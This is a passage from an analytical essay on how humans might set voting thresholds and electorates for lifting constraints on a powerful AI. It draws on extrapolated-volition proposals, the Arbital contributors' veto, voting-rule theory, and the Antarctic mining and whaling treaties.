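| Rule | New supporters needed to carry the release with 93 of 100 in favour | New objectors needed to block a release that all 100 favour |
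|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | none, it already passes | 12 |
| 95 per cent | 40 | 6 |
| 99 per cent | 600 | 2 |
| Unanimity | no number is enough | 1 |

Under the 95 per cent rule, one new objector cancels out 19 new supporters, which is also the ratio of losses that would justify that threshold. Newcomers whose opinions resemble everyone else's matter much less. If 96 per cent of them favour the release, it takes 200 of them to secure it, and if only 95 per cent do, no number is enough.

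Excluding people changes the result faster than adding them. Excluding the three people without a settled answer was enough to pass the 95 per cent rule, and excluding any three of the seven who do not endorse the release would do the same. Passing it by adding people would take 40 recruits. The answer to Baum's question about psychopaths could therefore decide a release even if the question concerns very few people.

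A larger electorate also makes unanimity harder to reach. If there is an even chance that no living person would object, and the dead would object independently at the same rate, the chance that none of the 117 billion people who have ever lived would object is about one in 20,000. Anyone who wants a workable unanimity rule therefore has a reason to keep the electorate small, but then the rule protects fewer beings. With a supermajority rule, designers can include more of them, but they have to consider whether the added members would tend to endorse or object.

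### People who may never exist

Future people have a strong claim to be counted, but they can't speak for themselves. Baum thinks that excluding children might do limited harm, because parents look after their interests. Future generations are less protected, because people tend to care less about the distant future than about the present. The Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years, so an AI that counts only the living could let them use up resources at the expense of a far larger number who come later. Yudkowsky also cared about the trillions who may live in the future, but he thought that some of the key decisions rightly belong to people now alive, who will create or become the minds that can reconsider those decisions.

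The usual democratic principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them doesn't settle who should have a say on the ban on new minds. Lifting the ban would affect the new minds more than anyone, but if it stays, they never exist and nothing affects them. Baum finds the same circularity with posthumans, people whom technology has changed so much that they are no longer quite human. Whether posthumans ever exist may depend on whether the AI gives them standing before they exist.

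Suppose the AI counted possible minds and found that they would be glad to exist. Forty of them for every hundred living people would be enough to meet the 95 per cent rule. A release could therefore be approved because it would create enough contented minds, and the more it would create, the larger its majority would be. Under unanimity, however, one possible mind that would regret existing could prevent all the others from being created.

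Nobody can survey or scan people who do not exist yet, so Baum suggests that somebody would have to vote for them by proxy. If the proxy casts one vote per future person, the proxy outvotes everyone alive today. It seems wiser to keep the proxy out of the count and grant a fixed power instead, such as the power to delay a release that would harm future people.

### Minds that can be copied

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss conscious software whose claims to resources and influence might be stronger than any human's. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* lists two grounds for such claims. Digital minds might be much better than humans at turning resources into well-being, and they might become far more numerous, because people can create AIs much faster than they can have children. According to *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing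 the World with Digital Minds'*, the paper seems to conflate these, since one mind outweighing a human is different from many minds outweighing humankind. The difference matters in a poll. If the AI gives each mind one vote, a mind capable of enormous happiness counts no more than a human, and digital minds can outvote living people only by outnumbering them. If it weighs strength of feeling, as Yudkowsky's original rules did, a few such minds might be enough.

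Baum notes that bacteria also outnumber us, but only AIs could do so while matching or exceeding human sophistication. He thinks it would arguably be unjust to deny them a vote merely because they would win, and compares this to apartheid South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. The comparison is uncomfortable, but it leaves out that the owner of a digital mind can choose how many copies to run, and so could create a majority in order to win a vote.

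Under a 95 per cent rule, about 156 billion supportive copies, or 19 for each living person, would be enough to approve a release that every living person opposed. About 432 million hostile copies could block a release that every living person favoured. Exact copying can't change the result under unanimity, because copying an endorser adds no objection and copying an objector only repeats an existing veto. But copies soon diverge. If each of a million copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of coming to object, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will.

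*Ideas wanted*, a post asking for suggestions about democracy among "ems" (human minds running as software), asks what happens to "one person, one vote" when a person can be copied repeatedly. All the copies of a person could share a single vote. This would remove the reward for copying, but it would be harsh on a copy who has lived separately for fifty years, and it gives no guidance about minds that aren't copies of anyone.

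Another possibility is to count only the minds that exist on a certain date. That suits Arbital's plan, which extrapolates everyone once, but a procedure for releasing constraints might run for centuries. If the list never changes, everyone on it will eventually be dead and their stored volitions will bind the living, even though Arbital left out the dead at the start. If the list grows, the problem of copies comes back.

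Baum quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who would avoid the problem by never building machines that deserve standing. His proposal is much the same as the ban on new minds. In deciding whether to lift that ban, the hundred people in the example would also be deciding who will vote on every other constraint. Before they are polled, they should at least know what votes the new minds would have.

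### The contributors' check

Some designers would not completely trust any electorate, even all of humankind. In Arbital's version of Yudkowsky's selfish majority scenario, 90 per cent of people would want to keep artificial people as slaves, however well the AI extrapolated their wishes. They would enjoy this so much that even a parliament giving extra weight to strong objections would side with them.

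The article argues that the ordinary reasons for deferring to a majority fail here. Fairness to the 90 per cent competes with fairness to the artificial people. The 90 per cent were not supporting the project, so nobody is betraying its supporters. From the minority's point of view, even after careful reflection, the majority has not reached a wiser answer.

Arbital's solution adds a second group that can veto the AI's plan. The AI first works out what everyone's extrapolated volition would have it do. It then extrapolates whether the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, would say yes or no to that plan. They can reject the plan as too horrible but can't amend it.

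If the contributors say no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's volitions that, given unchecked power, would act alone and without concern for others. The contributors vote on this fallback plan too. If they reject it, the AI shuts down safely, and the project either reconsiders or follows a course agreed in advance.

According to Arbital, the fallback is meant to have some poetic justice, because a person who thinks it is fine to act unilaterally has no grounds for complaint when somebody unilaterally removes that part of him. In the running example, suppose 60 of the 93 endorsers are entirely selfish. Removing them leaves 33 endorsers out of 40 people, or 82.5 per cent, so the release, which already failed a 95 per cent rule, now also fails a 90 per cent one.

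The filter could exclude people it shouldn't. A campaigner with unchecked power might abolish factory farming at once, acting unilaterally but out of concern for others. Arbital's descriptions of the filter vary slightly, and on some readings she would lose her vote along with the slaveowners.

The idea of a second body goes back to the 2004 paper, in which Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers could hold a vote to abandon the AI or delegate that choice to a Last Judge. In an online discussion in 2010, he said he was looking favourably on a veto for the extrapolated donors to his institute. Each donor would be weighted by the percentage of their income that they gave, or by some other measure of effort, and their only power would be to say no once. He recognised that the AI would have to be kept from designing a plan that narrowly avoided their veto. Somebody asked whether the weighting would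 reward people for earning less. It could, because a donor who gives 10,000 dollars out of 100,000 counts for 10 per cent, but if she moves to a job that pays 50,000 with generous perks, the same gift counts for 20 per cent.

Arbital's version replaces donors with contributors but leaves open how to measure a contribution. It mentions what people achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. The contributors also need a threshold for agreement among themselves. If it is 95 per cent, a single funder with 6 per cent of the weight can veto a plan for everyone on Earth.

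### Whom does the second body protect?

At the launch of an AI, the contributors' check does give outsiders some protection. The artificial people in Arbital's scenario have no vote in either body, but contributors who care about them can stop the plan. Selfish contributors could not use the check to get slaves of their own, because they can only reject plans. Their two yes-or-no votes let them choose among three outcomes (the first plan, the fallback or a shutdown), so they have about as much influence as Yudkowsky would have given programmers by allowing them three attempts.

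But the contributors may not be kinder than everyone else. Arbital assumes that its readers are likely to be contributors and on the side of the artificial people, and every project team will assume the same about itself. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, recalls the political scientist Robert Dahl's argument against guardianship, the idea that people with superior knowledge should rule. Dahl held that no identifiable group has ever shown the knowledge and virtue this would require. It would be surprising if contributors to an AI project were an exception, and although extrapolation might improve them, it would improve everyone else too.

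A body with a narrow veto may also use it for broader purposes. The European Union lets national parliaments object when a proposed law deals with something member states should handle themselves. If the objections represent a third of the parliaments' votes, the European Commission has to review the proposal. Rost describes the first case, in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action and the Commission withdrew it. Legal scholars found that the parliaments had mostly attacked the proposal's political merits. Contributors who were supposed to reject only horrors might likewise reject plans they merely disliked, and they would have a real veto, whereas the parliaments could only force a review.

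A launch and a release differ most in what happens after a refusal. If contributors refuse to launch an AI, Yudkowsky could say that humanity is no worse off than before. If they refuse a release, the AI stays under the old constraint, which they or their colleagues probably wrote. Even if 99 per cent of humankind wanted to correct the designers' mistake, the designers could veto the change, protecting their own first guess and leaving everyone else to bear the harm of keeping the constraint.

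Arbital defends a final refusal by arguing that "our own power may not be used against us". That argument is reasonable from people who have not yet switched the machine on, but much less convincing once the machine governs everybody's lives, because any powerful minority could make it. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used. Contributors who could keep all of humankind under a constraint indefinitely, and answer to nobody, would have this power however good their intentions.

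A contributors' check on releases should therefore be weaker than Arbital's check on the launch. Contributors might have the power to delay a release but not to forbid it, as the British House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year. That would give people time to look for an error in the extrapolation. The case for a full veto is stronger when nobody could reverse the release, as with lifting the ban on new minds, but that is a poor reason to give the veto to the people who built the AI. A body whose only task was to represent the new minds would have a stronger claim to it.

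## Can a majority avoid the threshold by changing the rules first?

A threshold of 95 per cent gives little protection if 60 per cent of the electorate can vote to lower it. They can cut it to 60 and then release the AI, so the effective threshold is 60. Californians did something similar in 2000. Local school bonds needed a two-thirds majority, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 per cent and passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond under either rule.

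Protecting a threshold with a second rule doesn't help if that rule is easy to change. Suppose lifting a constraint takes 95 per cent, changing that threshold takes 90, and changing the 90 takes 60. A group of 60 per cent has to vote three times instead of once, but it can still lift the constraint. The real threshold is the lowest in the chain, so a designer has to end the chain with a rule that also governs changes to itself. The draft European constitution of 2003 did this for some decisions. Where ministers had to act unanimously, only a unanimous European Council could let them act by a qualified majority instead.

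### What keeps a pair of thresholds in place

The economists Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, modelled which voting rules a society would keep. In their model, a constitution is a pair of numbers, (s, S). An ordinary change needs at least s votes out of n, and a change to s needs at least S votes.

At first, each voter i knows only the probability pᵢ that she will favour the change. Later she learns her own view and votes. She gets 1 if the result is the one she wants and 0 if it isn't, so her expected benefit from a threshold of s is

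Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × P(at least s − 1 others favour the change) + (1 − pᵢ) × P(at most s − 1 others favour it).

Suppose one threshold governs ordinary decisions and a second, S, is the number of votes needed to change the first. The pair is "self-stable" if, for every other value of the first threshold, fewer than S people expect to do better under it. Barberà and Jackson call California's old arrangement, a two-thirds rule that half the voters could amend, "inherently unstable".

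To illustrate the model with our own example, suppose 60 enthusiasts each have a 90 per cent chance of favouring a release, and 40 sceptics each have a 10 per cent chance. Raising the threshold from s to s + 1 matters only if exactly s people turn out to favour the release, so each person should support the increase only if she would probably not be one of them. If 31 people favoured the release, nearly all would be enthusiasts, and each enthusiast would have a slightly better than even chance of being among them. If 30 did, her chance would be below one half. Enthusiasts therefore want a threshold of 31, and by the same reasoning sceptics want 80.

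If the society starts with simple majority rule, the 60 enthusiasts would like to lower the threshold, so majority rule lasts only if an amendment needs at least 61 votes. With 70 enthusiasts and 30 sceptics, even the common combination of a majority for ordinary decisions and two thirds for amendments would fail, because the enthusiasts would have enough votes to amend it. Barberà and Jackson prove that every society has at least one self-stable pair of thresholds, but in many societies no single threshold is stable when used for both purposes.

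In the example, all 100 people would prefer an 80 per cent threshold to a 95 per cent one, so they would lower it even if an amendment required unanimity. This result depends on Barberà and Jackson's assumption that being outvoted and being blocked are equally bad.

| How bad an unwanted release is | Threshold the 60 want | Threshold the 40 want | Does a 95 per cent rule last? |
|---|---|---|---|
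| As bad as an unwanted retention | 31 | 80 | No, everyone would lower it |
| 19 times as bad | 65 | 98 | Yes, if amendments need at least 61 votes |

When the stakes would justify a 95 per cent rule, the sceptics defend it and only the enthusiasts want to lower it. The enthusiasts could do so if amending the rule required 60 per cent agreement, but not if it required 61 per cent.

Barberà and Jackson identify which voting rules would survive a vote to change them, but a rule that survives can still protect a foolish constraint. The voters in their model are also unsure of their own future views. Extrapolated people know more, and most of them will know which side they are on when the constraint already exists. Barberà and Jackson show that when voters know this, a last-minute vote on the threshold can't affect the outcome if the same threshold governs both votes. If 94 people want a release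 that needs 95 votes, they will also want to lower the threshold, but that takes 95 votes too. To prevent people from avoiding the release threshold this way, the amendment threshold must be at least as high.

The same protection should apply to raising the threshold. If 60 per cent could raise it, a temporary majority that liked a constraint could entrench it by requiring unanimity to lift it. But if moving the threshold in either direction required a large majority, people might be stuck with a meta-rule they can't remove, as Yudkowsky feared. A designer could let a smaller majority set thresholds for constraints not yet written, and require 95 per cent to change the threshold for an existing one. Most people would not know how they would vote on an unwritten constraint, so they would have little reason to rig the rule.

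### Changing who votes

A majority that can't change the threshold may be able to meet it by changing the electorate. In 1911 the House of Lords voted 131 to 114 to give up its veto over most British laws. The government had warned that if the Lords refused, the King would create hundreds of new peers to outvote the existing ones.

Suppose 60 people out of 100 want a release that needs 95 per cent, and a simple majority decides who belongs to the electorate. The 60 could admit 700 new supporters, which would give them 760 votes out of 800, or 95 per cent. They could also exclude 37 of the 40 objectors and win with 60 votes out of 63. Under unanimity, adding supporters would not help them, but they could still exclude all 40 objectors. A unanimity rule therefore protects people only if nobody can remove them from the electorate.

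One safeguard is to require a release to pass in both the old electorate and the new one for some years after any change in membership. A release with 60 votes out of 100 in the old electorate would then fail, whomever the majority admitted or excluded. The electorate could still grow, and newcomers could help block a release immediately, but their votes could not make up for a shortfall among the old members until the waiting period ended. That delay would be hard on newcomers suffering under a constraint.

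### One part at a time

A majority can also divide a release into parts. Suppose 100 people vote separately, under a 90 per cent rule, on whether the AI may create new minds, copy them, and hire them out. A different 10 people object to each part, so each part passes with 90 votes. Each objector loses 5 from the part she dislikes and gains 1 from each of the other two, which leaves her 3 worse off overall. All 30 objectors would therefore have voted against the whole package, and it would have won only 70 votes.

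If k parts each pass with exactly the threshold share t, and nobody objects to more than one part, support for the whole package can be as low as 1 − k(1 − t). With ten parts under a 90 per cent rule, it can be zero. Each part of a three-part package would need about 96.7 per cent support to guarantee 90 per cent support for the whole.

This is awkward for a cautious designer, who has good reasons to release an AI in stages and to ask about each large use separately. The stages are safer if each poll asks both whether people want the next part and whether they prefer the combined result, including that part, to the original constraint. In the example, creating minds would pass with 90 votes. Copying them would then fail, because only 80 people would prefer both changes to none. But if hiring out minds had come second instead of copying, and the objections to it had been milder, it would have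 passed, so whoever decides the order still has some power.

Unanimity protects better against splitting a change into parts. If everyone endorses each part knowing the earlier parts are in force, everyone with consistent preferences prefers the final result to the original constraint. This protection fails if the AI asks about each part as though it were the only change. Everyone might let an AI either design viruses for medical use or run laboratories with no humans inside, even if nobody wants it to do both.

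It also fails if unanimity means only that nobody objects. If no one minds the AI using 1 per cent more electricity than it does now, 70 such increases would double its consumption without anyone objecting.

A majority that can decide what a rule means may not need to amend it. The United States Senate's rules require 60 votes to end debate, and a two-thirds vote to end debate on changing those rules. In 2013, 52 senators voted to overturn a ruling on how the rules applied to nominations, which allowed a simple majority to end debate on most nominations. A ban on new minds has a similar weakness, because somebody has to define a mind. If the AI's designers adjust its test for persons so that fewer computations qualify, they have partly released it without a poll. Requiring unanimity helps only if a change in the definition counts as a release.

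| Route | Under a 95 per cent rule | Under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold first | Open if an amendment needs fewer votes | Open if an amendment needs fewer votes |
| Admit supporters | Open | Closed |
| Exclude objectors | Open | Open |
| Split the release | Open | Closed if each poll takes the earlier parts into account |
| Redefine the constraint | Open | Open |

### Mining in Antarctica

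The treaty that bans mining in Antarctica blocks several of these routes. Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), known as the Madrid Protocol, prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The Protocol came into force on 14 January 1998, after ratification by all 26 states that had a vote in Antarctic affairs in 1991 (the Consultative Parties).

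Until 2048, the Protocol can change only if all the Consultative Parties agree, according to the official notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013*. After that, any one of them can demand a conference to review it. The conference can adopt an amendment only with a majority of all the Parties, including at least 20 (three quarters) of the 26 that were Consultative Parties in 1991. The amendment takes effect only once three quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26 from 1991.

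After 2048, the founders therefore keep their individual vetoes, but later members lose theirs. Three quarters of 29 Consultative Parties, the number after the Czech Republic became one in 2014, is 22, so the 26 founders could bring an amendment into force without the other three. The three-quarters condition would require ratifications beyond the founders' only if there were at least 35 Consultative Parties. Because the list of founders is fixed, nobody can weaken their vetoes by admitting new states. A new state must also ratify the Protocol before the existing Consultative Parties can admit it.

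Another clause makes it hard for pro-mining states to get the ban lifted first and argue about safeguards later. The fifth paragraph of Article 25, which a Japanese government website reproduces under the heading *The Antarctic Treaty*, keeps the ban in force unless a binding legal regime for mining exists. That regime must include an agreed way to decide whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.

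The ban continues indefinitely unless it is amended, and does not expire in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol* confirms this and notes that the Parties reaffirmed their commitment to the ban in 2016. Tracey writes in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* that people often misunderstand the ban's status.

However, if a conference adopts an amendment to the ban and the amendment has not come into force within three years, any Party may give notice to leave the Protocol, and its departure takes effect two years later. Since no conference can take place before 2048, nobody can leave by this route before 2053. Once 20 founders and a majority of the Parties have voted for mining, a single founder can keep the ban in force, but it can't stop other states from leaving. The threshold for some mining is therefore well below unanimity.

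The same 26 states had to agree unanimously to create the ban and must agree unanimously to remove it. That symmetry is missing when an AI designer imposes a constraint without asking anybody but requires everyone's endorsement to lift it. The ban's history also shows how a veto can lead to a more cautious outcome. A 1988 agreement would have allowed regulated mining, but it could take effect only if every state with a territorial claim joined. Australia and France refused, and the Parties adopted the ban in 1991.

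### Whales

Under the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), the International Whaling Commission decides most matters by a simple majority of the members voting, but it needs three quarters to amend the Schedule, the part of the treaty that sets catch limits. In 1982, the Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero. Lifting that ban also requires three quarters.

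Any government can join the Convention by giving written notice, and each member has one vote. In the five years before the 1982 vote, the Commission's membership roughly doubled, mostly because countries that did not hunt whales joined. So even a real prohibition with a demanding threshold passed partly because the electorate had changed.

In 2018 Japan proposed a package it called the "Way Forward". According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018), the package included catch limits for some species, a committee for sustainable whaling, and a simple majority for future Schedule amendments. The Commission could not make that last change itself, because the three-quarters rule is in the Convention, not the Schedule. A draft resolution from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs therefore called for a diplomatic conference to amend the Convention.

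A resolution needs only a simple majority, so Japan could have tried to pass that part of the package separately. The campaign groups Greenpeace, IFAW and WWF objected to another part, which would have committed the Commission to set catch limits in 2020. They cited a long-standing decision that a resolution can't bind the Commission to change the Schedule later. Japan then made its resolution conditional on the Schedule amendment, so the whole package depended on a three-quarters vote. According to the next day's report, *Highlights and images for 14 September 2018*, the package won 27 votes, with 41 against and two abstentions. It needed 51 of the 68 votes cast. The episode shows that states try to change the threshold, but because the package didn't get a simple majority, it doesn't show that the three-quarters rule would have stopped a popular attempt.

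Japan left the Commission in the middle of 2019, under a rule that lets a government leave on 30 June if it gives notice by 1 January, and resumed commercial whaling that year. In 2026 it authorised a catch of up to 412 whales, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). An amendment to the Schedule does not bind a government that objects to it within a set period, so Norway, which had objected, could resume commercial whaling in 1993 without leaving. The Convention also exempts whales killed under permits for scientific research. Japan used such permits for three decades, although the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify.

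The three-quarters rule makes existing arrangements hard to change, which sometimes means less protection for whales. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* reports that a proposed South Atlantic sanctuary fell four votes short in October 2026. Greenpeace said that two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, did not attend the meeting. Environmental groups also say that Japan has assembled African and Caribbean allies who represent its interests in the Commission, so it may still influence a body whose rules no longer bind it. Supporters of commercial whaling failed again at the same meeting. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that a resolution from Antigua and Barbuda was withdrawn on the last day.

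### When nobody can leave

After losing a vote on commercial whaling, Japan left the International Whaling Commission and resumed hunting. Under a single dominant AI, a majority that fell short of the threshold couldn't leave. Such an AI may seem to need an especially high threshold, because the people who object to a release couldn't escape it either.

But leaving would not help the objectors in either treaty. A country that wants to save whales gains nothing by leaving the Commission, since other countries can go on killing them. Exit helps people who want to do what the rule forbids. Without it, a mistaken constraint does them more harm, while an unwanted release does objectors about as much harm as before, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose an objector loses 19 from an unwanted release (L), and an endorser loses 1 from an unwanted retention (R) because she can leave. The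 formula L/(L + R) then gives a threshold of 95 per cent. If she would lose 3 when she can't leave, the threshold falls to 19/22, or about 86 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and for some constraints the effect is reversed. If the AI wanted to relax a noise limit in one city, residents who hated the noise could move, so being able to leave would mostly help the objectors.

The option to leave also makes it harder for a holdout to demand concessions. A founding state of the Madrid Protocol might value the ban at 10, well-regulated mining at 4, and mining by states that have left the Protocol at 0. If it refuses to ratify an amendment and the others leave, it gets 0, so it has a reason to accept 4. Under a dominant AI, the others couldn't put that pressure on a holdout by leaving, so she could demand more in return for her consent.

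For some constraints, the AI could offer a substitute for exit. If it may not read private messages, it could be released from that limit only for people who agree, much as Norway's objection exempted Norway from the moratorium. No threshold is necessary if each person's choice affects only that person, though messages have at least two parties. A ban on new minds can't be lifted person by person, because nobody can opt out of a world that contains them.

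People can also escape a constitution by ignoring its amendment rule, as the Philadelphia convention did. An AI that enforced its own amendment rule could prevent this, so a mistake in that rule might be permanent. The AI's designers could reduce this danger, without letting anyone leave, by allowing a small minority to demand a fresh extrapolation while keeping the threshold for release high. The Madrid Protocol similarly lets a single Consultative Party make the others hold a conference after 2048, although that party can't make them change anything.

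The rules would have to limit how often anyone could run a new poll. If each poll had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly approving a release, daily polls over 30 years would have about a two-in-three chance of producing at least one false approval.
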